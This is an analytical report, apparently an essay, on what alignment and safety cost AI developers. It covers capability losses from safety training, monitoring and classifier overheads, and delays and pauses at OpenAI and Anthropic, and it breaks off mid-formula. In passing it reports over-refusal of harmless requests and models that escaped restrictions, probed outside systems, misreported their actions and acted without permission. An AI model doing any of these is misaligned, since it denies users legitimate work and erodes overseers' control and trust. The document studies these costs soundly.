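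Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one of these goals did much worse than chance at judging the other. The conflict was weaker in larger reward models. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a tiny reward model and by 1.5% in the largest.

### The loss in reasoning models

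Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, which makes them better at maths and science. A developer can train a model to reason and then align it. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this sequence on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

They trained copies of the model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer responses, going through the set five times. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every response had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the responses contained long reasoning written by another model. In the table, accuracy is the average of three maths and science benchmarks, and the last column is the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

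| | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable but also more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated those answers but left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

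Two other reasoning models each lost about 15 points on a science benchmark after DirectRefusal training. After SafeChain training, one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only one point but still gave harmful answers to 42% of the harmful questions. The other, LIMO, lost eight points with SafeChain and became very slightly more harmful.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this training sequence. But the sequence was very simple. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and included no ordinary problems, which would have maintained the model's reasoning ability. Five passes over examples with identical short reasoning may also have taught the model to end its reasoning early.

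Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the main problem was unfamiliar training text. Before training a model, they had it rewrite each safety example in its own words, and they discarded the failed rewrites. Training on the original DirectRefusal data cut the average accuracy of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten data cut it only to 48.7%. The average safety score was 96.3% with the rewritten data, three points lower than with the original.

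Rewriting helped much less with a third dataset, STAR-1, where it raised accuracy from 40.7% to 44.1%. Unfamiliar text therefore explains much of the loss in some cases, but not all of it, since even the best result was nine points below the starting score.

### Protecting general skills during safety training

Gradient projection is a more direct defence against forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use about 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers to estimate which directions of change in the parameters matter for those two skills. They then remove the part of each safety update that lies along those directions.

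Suppose a model had only two parameters, and a safety update would change the first by 3 and the second by 4. If the model's truthfulness depends only on the first, projection drops the 3 and keeps the 4. More generally, for an important direction *u* of length one, the method replaces the safety gradient *g* with

*g* − (*g* · *u*)*u*

where *g* · *u* is the amount of *g* that points along *u*. This protects the chosen skill only when each step is small, and the important directions shift as the model learns, so the method has to re-estimate them regularly.

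The researchers trained chat models from the Qwen and Llama families for safety in two stages, first on sample answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They compared projection with ordinary safety training and with a version that mixed in 10,000 general examples. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Higher scores are better on every test.

| | Before | Ordinary safety training | General examples mixed in | Gradient projection |
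|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| Coping with misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |

Projection almost eliminated the loss in instruction-following without weakening refusals. But about half of the loss in handling misleading wording remained, and general knowledge fell slightly further than with ordinary training. Projection was less effective on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, where ordinary safety training cut the instruction-following score from 67.3 to 43.3 and the score with projection was 57.7.

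A developer that uses this method also has to know in advance which skills its customers will need, because protecting one skill may not protect others. In one test, protecting helpfulness alone did little to prevent a fall in factual accuracy. The method also takes more computing time. The first stage of safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes in its ordinary form, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general examples mixed in.

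### Rewarding safe reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning in place of a fixed set of refusals. The model writes its own reasoning and answer to a harmful request, and a separate AI model grades the result. It gives credit for

- recognising the danger in the reasoning;
- keeping harmful details out of both the reasoning and the answer;
- giving an answer that agrees with the reasoning;
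- offering safe, useful advice along with the refusal.

During the same training, the model also solves maths, coding and general problems, and gets a reward for correct answers. SAVeR² compares the gradients for safety and reasoning at every step and adjusts the safety update only if it would reduce the reasoning reward. In theory, the safety part of each small step then does not harm reasoning. This applies only to the kinds of problem in the training data, and small errors can add up over many steps.

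The average score on five maths, coding and knowledge benchmarks went from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. Safety scores rose by 28 to 52 points. The researchers also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, and their main results include no maths or coding scores for it.

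Some losses don't show up in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. That drop would matter to a customer who buys a model for programming, however well it did on other tests.

Overcaution is a bigger problem. Safety training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless requests chosen to look suspicious from about 5% to 48%. This appears to be the same model that kept its maths and coding average, because its safety scores exactly match those in the main comparison. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced refusals to 22% but also lowered the safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. Typical customers would see fewer refusals, because everyday requests look much less suspicious than these, but people who work in medicine or computer security might see them often.

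### Starting during pretraining

Alignment work can begin before a model has learned to chat. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. For one model, about 1% of the data consisted of artificial articles, stories and papers in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well. The idea is that a model learns from such text how an AI assistant is likely to act, and then acts that way itself.

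The researchers tested the models on questions about deception, power-seeking, avoiding shutdown and similar behaviour. Each question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra text chose it 9% of the time. On questions whose scenarios the extra text did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Most of the difference remained after both models went through the same chat and safety training. When both were then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% and 9%.

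This comparison is cleaner than most before-and-after tests because the finished models differ mainly in the extra text. Across seven capability benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 49% and the model trained on the extra text throughout pretraining averaged 45%. The latter scored 11 points lower on a test of physical common sense, but its instruction-following was no different.

A version that received the text only in the last 1% of pretraining averaged 47% and kept most of the improvement in behaviour, although its general knowledge score fell by six points. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model without repeating the most expensive stage of training. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because of the expense, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

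### Converting a loss into computing power

Benchmark points have no price, so a developer cannot set them directly against its revenue. Leike's measure, the extra inference compute needed to win back the lost score, comes closer to one. If an aligned model has to write *n* answers on a share *f* of its tasks, and one answer on the rest, the tax is

*f* × (*n* − 1)

For Leike's two examples in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, this gives 100% and 30%.

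The results of Huang and colleagues can roughly illustrate the size of the tax. Suppose the model has the same chance of success on every question, its attempts are independent, and someone can always pick out a correct answer. After SafeChain, the model is right 56.3% of the time. If it tried every question twice, the second attempt would succeed where the first had failed on about 25% of questions (0.437 × 0.563). To recover the lost seven points, it therefore needs a second attempt on about 29% of questions, a 29% tax. After DirectRefusal, it is right only 32.5% of the time and needs an average of about 2.6 attempts per question to regain its original accuracy, a tax of roughly 160%.

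If running the model normally costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue, the SafeChain tax would add 9 cents and the DirectRefusal tax would add 48 cents. A company might accept an extra 9 cents, but an extra 48 would rule out most products.

These assumptions are generous, so the true cost could be much higher. A model that has lost the ability to solve a certain kind of problem will fail however many attempts it gets. Extra attempts also help little when nobody can tell which answer is right, as often happens with legal advice or business plans. They help more in programming, because a computer can test the code by running it.

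### From research models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments probably overstate how much capability a commercial developer's model would lose when trained to refuse. University researchers usually take a finished open model and train it further on only a small safety dataset. A commercial laboratory can change the pretraining text, mix safety examples with ordinary work and try hundreds of settings before release. DeepSeek, for example, describes the last stage of R1's training as improving helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning at the same time.

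Even among open models, the size of the loss varies widely with the method. In the SAVeR² experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by less than four points on average, compared with the 31-point drop that DirectRefusal caused in s1.1-32B. *Thomson* (2026) describes a carefully tuned method that shifted two large models' viewpoints on disputed geopolitical topics by about 75 points on a 100-point scale, while their general capability changed by no more than a point. The method targeted political viewpoint rather than safety, but the result shows that training can change a model's behaviour a great deal with little loss of capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

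Researchers who propose a remedy also have a reason to choose a starting method with a large tax, since that leaves more room for improvement. Rewriting recovered 30 points for s1.1-7B partly because the original data had done so much damage, so a developer that never used such data would gain less.

The experiments may also understate how much alignment training reduces capability, because most of them test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusal may be one of the easier behaviors to teach, since Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce it. A model that refuses reliably may still flatter its users or hide its mistakes, including in the legitimate work that people mainly pay for.

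There is much less evidence on the cost of making models honest or reliable. InstructGPT became both more truthful on TruthfulQA and easier to use, which is encouraging, but the questions in that test have known answers. Teaching a model to report honestly on work that people struggle to check could add far more to development costs than teaching it a set of refusals, because it depends on the new evaluation methods that Leike expected developers to need. Tice and colleagues tested for deception and power-seeking, which is closer to the problem, but a model that picks the right action from two written options may not take it during a long task. Their models were too weak to attempt such tasks.

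## What safeguards cost once a model is in use

Some safeguards run alongside a finished model, so their costs continue for as long as people use it. The developer needs computing power to check the model's inputs and outputs. The checks also catch some legitimate requests, which the system then refuses or sends to a weaker model. The developer may also set conditions that some customers won't accept, such as keeping a record of conversations.

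Most of these safeguards target misuse, which is related to alignment but is a different problem. A model that did exactly what its users asked would still need a filter to stop people from getting help with a biological weapon. Spending on safeguards therefore overlaps only partly with spending on alignment. A good filter reduces the need for refusal training, and some monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. The running costs of safeguards show how developers respond when safety costs them money, but they are weak evidence of what it costs to make a model honest.

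### OpenAI's 20%

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a new monitoring system for its most capable models and a temporary pause in some of their training. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If a serious breach seems likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Spending on this system is closer to alignment spending than a misuse filter is, because the system monitors the model's behavior rather than the customer's.

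OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This is not a share of OpenAI's total computing or of the full cost of a training run. If monitored inference made up 40% of a project's computing, monitoring would add 8% to that computing.

Inference usually means serving customers, but reinforcement learning also needs a lot of it because the model attempts each task many times. OpenAI required the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model could use tools, if the model was at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a stronger, unreleased model, the requirement covered all use with tools. The 20% is therefore an estimate for training, testing and internal use. OpenAI gave no figure for customer traffic and said the cost varied substantially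 between workloads.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the overhead. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the overhead will reduce OpenAI's profit margins instead. But monitoring during training is a development cost, like researchers' pay, and no company bills customers separately for such costs. OpenAI could still recover the money through its general prices.

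### How Anthropic's overhead fell

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI models, to check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and block what they catch. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that, on customer traffic, using one classifier for requests and another for answers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic noted that the rise in refusals, about 19 in its sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

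A year later the overhead was about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. The overheads in the table are relative to the 2025 type of system, not to the model the classifiers protect.

| | Computing cost | Customer queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
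| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the first design adds 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the last adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar figure, roughly 1%, for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0.

Reading requests and answers together made the system more accurate but more expensive, because a fairly large classifier had to follow every answer as the model wrote it. In the third design, a classifier about a third as expensive checked all the traffic first and passed only a tenth of it to the larger one. Together, the two cost about 43% as much as running the larger classifier on everything (a third plus a tenth). A newer classifier model and more efficient software had already cut the cost by two thirds.

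The last design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to calculations the main model has already done. In an example using Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe needs so little computation that nearly all the remaining cost comes from the 5.5% of traffic it passes on.

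Anthropic describes a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this overstates the improvement because the two numbers come from different tests. In the later comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the final version cut refusals by about a third. The two designs in between refused even fewer. The 0.05% comes from a trial on a month of real traffic and counts every query the system would have refused, including any it was right to refuse.

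The same classifiers would add more than 1% to the cost of running a cheaper model, and about 5% if that model cost a fifth as much to run as Opus 4.0. Even so, these results weaken one part of Amodei's worry that companies will drop such classifiers to save money. Removing the 2025 classifiers would have saved almost a quarter of the cost of running the model, while removing the new ones from Opus 4.0 would save about 1%.

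OpenAI's monitoring also starts with lightweight detectors and passes on suspicious cases, but its overhead is about 20 times Anthropic's. This is probably because its investigators have to follow long sequences of actions and look for many kinds of misbehaviour, while Anthropic's classifiers look for a few dangerous subjects. OpenAI's system was also new, and its overhead may fall as Anthropic's did.

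### Requests sent to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers. When they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as a suspected attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests.

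This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many queries. If a session had 20 queries and each had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of sessions would be affected. The rate is also an average, and the effect varies widely between customers. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could lose access to the better model for nearly all their work, while an accountant could see no change.

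An answer from a weaker model is usually better than a refusal, but the customer still loses some quality. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards affected about 15% of tasks. If those tasks were as hard as the rest, the diversion lowered the overall score by about 0.8 points. This loss was small, but Fable 5 was already slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 24.0%.

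Anthropic chose to flag many requests that were probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than at any earlier launch. In the month before launch, the company also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which took them away from other work.

Anthropic first tightened the restrictions and then loosened them. On 30 June, it announced a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no new overall rate. On 7 August, it narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The remaining fallbacks went to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 still could not help with professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1, released in September, had 60%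 fewer false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

Anthropic could instead have held the model back until the biology classifier was more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. By releasing the model sooner, the company accepted a higher cost of lost performance (*P* in the decision rule) to reduce the cost of delay (*dm*). This probably served the company well, because few of its customers are biologists, but served those biologists poorly.

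Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's restrictions from users, a limit on the model's help with developing advanced AI models. Fortune reported that, after complaints, Anthropic made the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard may avoid some complaints for a while, but customers who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak or restricted, and may take their work elsewhere.

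### Keeping records of conversations

From 9 June, Anthropic also kept all prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the purpose as "trust and safety": the records would help the company detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives in its classifiers. Anthropic promised not to train models on them. The policy changed the terms only for organisations that previously had an agreement that Anthropic would keep no data.

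Those organisations included some valuable customers, and many of them objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that privacy rules had prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use. Anthropic discussed the policy with more than 100 business customers and found that they generally understood the safety reasons, but that many still had difficulty using the models under those terms.

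Anthropic changed course within three months. In September it announced a system that would store the records in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer, with access for safety checks. The month before, OpenAI had announced its own way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data, so Anthropic risked losing these buyers to OpenAI. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep the data on their own servers.

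Before the replacement was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention, giving up a safeguard it had described as important. This supports the customer-demand version of the argument, at least for safeguards that conflict with something buyers need. But Anthropic also paid to develop a replacement when it could have dropped the requirement, which suggests that it still valued the monitoring.

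Anthropic also discussed Fable's data retention issues in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes the discussion on page 49 and lists the issues among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, though revenue still grew by 45% over three months, to $16.8 billion. He also mentions the unpopularity of some other Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip, so the slower growth cannot show how many sales Anthropic lost because of the retention rule.

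### What an overhead does to profit

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Suppose again that running a model costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue, and that there are no other direct costs. The gross margin is then 70%. If a safeguard adds a fraction *o* to the running cost of a share *q* of customer traffic, the margin falls by

0.30 × *q* × *o*

as long as prices and sales stay the same.

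| | Running cost per $100 of sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $30.00 | 70.0% |
| 1% overhead on all traffic | $30.30 | 69.7% |
| 20% overhead on half the traffic | $33.00 | 67.0% |
| 20% overhead on all traffic | $36.00 | 64.0% |
| 23.7% overhead on all traffic | $37.11 | 62.9% |

The 20% rows are hypothetical because OpenAI's estimate was not for customer traffic. The falls in margin also depend on the starting cost, and would be twice as large if running the model took 60 cents of each dollar of revenue.

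Six percentage points can matter a lot to a company that spends most of its gross profit on research and staff. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%, or about $1.8 billion in profit. Six percent of that quarter's revenue would be about $1 billion, more than half of the profit, while 0.3% would be about $50 million.

Gross margin doesn't show the cost of losing customers. If a developer loses 1% of its sales because of a safeguard, its revenue and running costs both fall by 1%, so its margin is still 70%. But it has lost 70 cents of gross profit for every $100 it used to sell, more than twice the 30 cents that a 1% computing overhead would cost. Losing about 9% of sales would reduce gross profit as much as a 20% overhead on all traffic. A rule that keeps out banks and hospitals could therefore cost a developer far more than running its classifiers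 does, even though the rule needs hardly any computing power.

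## What delaying or pausing a model has cost

Developers can add up what their safeguards cost to run, but their accounts don't show the sales they missed by delaying a model. The evidence on delay comes from individual cases, and judging each one means guessing what would have happened without it. The cost also depends on what the developer delays. Holding back a finished model loses sales from the first day, while pausing training loses none until the next model would have gone on sale, and the developer may have caught up by then.

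### GPT-4 and the first Claude

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reported that OpenAI's alignment process had shortened from nine months to three by early 2023, but GPT-4 did not fit this trend. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, saying then that it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned.

The wait seems to have cost OpenAI little. In November 2022 it launched ChatGPT, which ran on an older model and drew in users while work on GPT-4 continued. No competitor was selling a better chatbot at the time. An early version of GPT-4 was also on the market before the official launch. Microsoft revealed on launch day that its Bing search engine had been using it for five weeks. Part of the six months probably went to ordinary product development anyway.

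Anthropic took a bigger commercial risk by delaying its first model, an early version of Claude that it trained in the spring of 2022. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and began offering it to customers once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic mainly worried that releasing Claude might speed up AI progress, not that the model was faulty. ChatGPT came out first and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Claude went on sale that March, on the same day as GPT-4.

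This is probably the delay that permanently lost a developer customers, if any did. But Claude might not have taken ChatGPT's place even if Anthropic had released it earlier. Anthropic was about a year old and had much less money and computing power than OpenAI, so it might have struggled to serve a sudden surge of users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and was surprised by its success. Anyone estimating the cost of waiting in mid-2022 would have reached a low number, because an estimate based on current sales leaves out the small chance of missing an enormous new market, which made up most of the expected cost.

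### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model then close to release. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

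Both accounts may be true. A developer that learns the same things in less time has reduced the time-to-deployment tax without making anyone worse off. But someone who explores a model for two months may find things that the designers of an automated test didn't think to measure. Running both kinds of test on the same model and comparing the results would show how much the shorter one misses. Without that comparison, the change fits the opportunity-cost argument but doesn't prove that OpenAI's testing got worse.

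### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public because it was unusually good at hacking. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic gave access to government and technology partners and to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. By June the programme covered roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's plans to list its shares. Other customers waited about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with more safeguards on 9 June.

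A rival with an equally good model could have used those two months to take Anthropic's customers. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Customers who wanted a model for exploiting flaws probably had no better alternative. The lead was smaller elsewhere, and on the general test of AI agents mentioned earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than even Fable 5.

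Investors don't seem to have minded the restriction. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the restriction itself became a selling point, but the rise is poor evidence for that because Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast. It does show that a company could hold back its best model for two months and still raise money on excellent terms.

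### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

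The government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline, with a stricter cybersecurity filter. People who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited slightly longer.

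This case is useful because the government imposed it on Anthropic, regardless of whether June was a convenient month for the company. A company is more likely to delay a model voluntarily when it expects the delay to be cheap, for instance because its rivals are behind or the model isn't very good yet. Voluntary delays may therefore make absence from the market look less costly than it usually is.

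Even so, the commercial damage appears to have been small. Bove judged that Anthropic's return had restored the market to its earlier state. The revenue figures show no obvious loss either. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a reported projection of $10.9 billion in revenue for the quarter then under way. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion in the following quarter, which implies that it took in about $11.6 billion in the projected quarter. But the projection may have been cautious, and neither figure shows what Fable 5 would have earned in the 19 days it was unavailable.

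Several things kept the cost down. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, so customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. Few of them can have come to depend on Fable 5 after only three days. OpenAI was poorly placed to take advantage because the government required a preview of its new GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. An absence of the same length could have cost far more if a rival had launched a better model that week, or if businesses had spent a year building on Fable 5.

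The suspension was worse than a delay in one respect, because withdrawing a model overnight interrupts work customers have already begun and may make them hesitate to rely on that supplier again. Bove pointed to a similar worry among investors, who could hardly ignore the risk that the government might switch off Anthropic's products at any time, though Anthropic still filed its prospectus in October. These problems come from the lack of warning, so a developer that plans a delay for alignment work can avoid most of them by giving customers notice.

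### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its models got past their restrictions and reached outside systems without permission. It also delayed one new model and cancelled the release of another.

| | Timing | What OpenAI held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller runs resumed first, and the largest restarted on 28 August |
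| Astra | Several weeks, ending in early September | Parts of the model's development and its release | General release, with limits on advanced cybersecurity work |
| Second pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | The release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |

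During the first pause, OpenAI put its largest training runs on hold but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had meanwhile found that Astra might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. On 7 August, it told Axios that it would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had not previously announced a launch date, so the exact length of the delay to customers is unknown.

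OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the date of the second pause, but the public learned of it several days after it began. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need to pause again.

OpenAI described these pauses as costly in two statements, neither of which gave an amount. In August it wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later described a pause in training and evaluation as carrying a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants common rules for the whole industry, which gives it a reason to stress what it sacrifices by acting alone.

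Customers still wanted Astra when it arrived. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that demand had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. Some buyers may have left during the wait, but OpenAI still had more than it could serve. The shortage also suggests that the delay cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with spare chips. A developer short of chips has to take some from older models to run a new one, so during a delay it can keep earning money by running the older models on those chips.

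Anthropic did not join the first pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company maintained its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* added that Anthropic pointed to its 186-page risk report. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 in September. At a staff meeting that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult. Leike had written in early 2023 that if alignment fell behind capabilities, slowing or pausing AI progress would be "a very difficult coordination problem".

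OpenAI's decision to pause without Anthropic is some evidence against the strongest version of the opportunity-cost argument, that no company can afford to stop alone. But the pauses were short, and carrying on would also have been costly. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the laboratories to slow down, and another serious incident could have brought lawsuits or new restrictions. Such public incidents raise the share of the harm that the developer expects to bear (*s* in the decision rule). A less public problem with the same potential for harm might not have led to a pause.

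The second pause also helped people outside OpenAI. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found flaws that it then repaired. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. Attackers could have used it to run their own programs on other people's computers. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. OpenAI cannot charge all those users for the repair, so its accounts show the cost of the pause but very little of this benefit.

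### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete more difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

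OpenAI turned to improving later models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers who would have bought GPT-6.1 Astra in October therefore waited at most about six weeks, and the original Astra remained available. This case is close to ideal evidence on delay and lacks only an estimate of the missed sales.

Those sales may have been smaller than the model's abilities suggest. A business could lose a lot of money if an AI agent changed its files without permission and then gave a false account of what it had done, and it might cancel its subscription after one such incident. Holding GPT-6.1 Astra back may therefore have been partly ordinary quality control, which a company would do for profit alone.

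The dishonesty is more interesting because customers often can't see it. OpenAI acted on it before release, but its motive is hard to judge. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, and it would have been awkward to launch a model that the company's own researchers had criticised.

### What a day costs

Delaying a new model costs a company only the extra profit that model would have earned, because the company keeps selling its old ones. For Anthropic, a day's delay would therefore cost far less than a day's revenue, which averaged about $183 million in the third quarter ($16.8 billion in total).

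If the new model raised revenue by 10%, or $18.3 million a day, and running it cost 30 cents per extra dollar of revenue, as in the earlier example, the added profit would be about $12.8 million a day. The 10% is a guess, but Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit. The company took in about $5.2 billion more in the third quarter than in the second, or $57 million a day. Even if one model had brought in all of that, the added profit would have been about $40 million a day.

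Some of the missed profit may come back. A company that waits a month for a better model before starting a big programming project will still pay for the project. Someone who would have used the model to answer this month's emails will not answer them again next month. A fuller estimate of the cost of a delay is

*d* × *a* × (1 − *r*) + *L* + *K*

where

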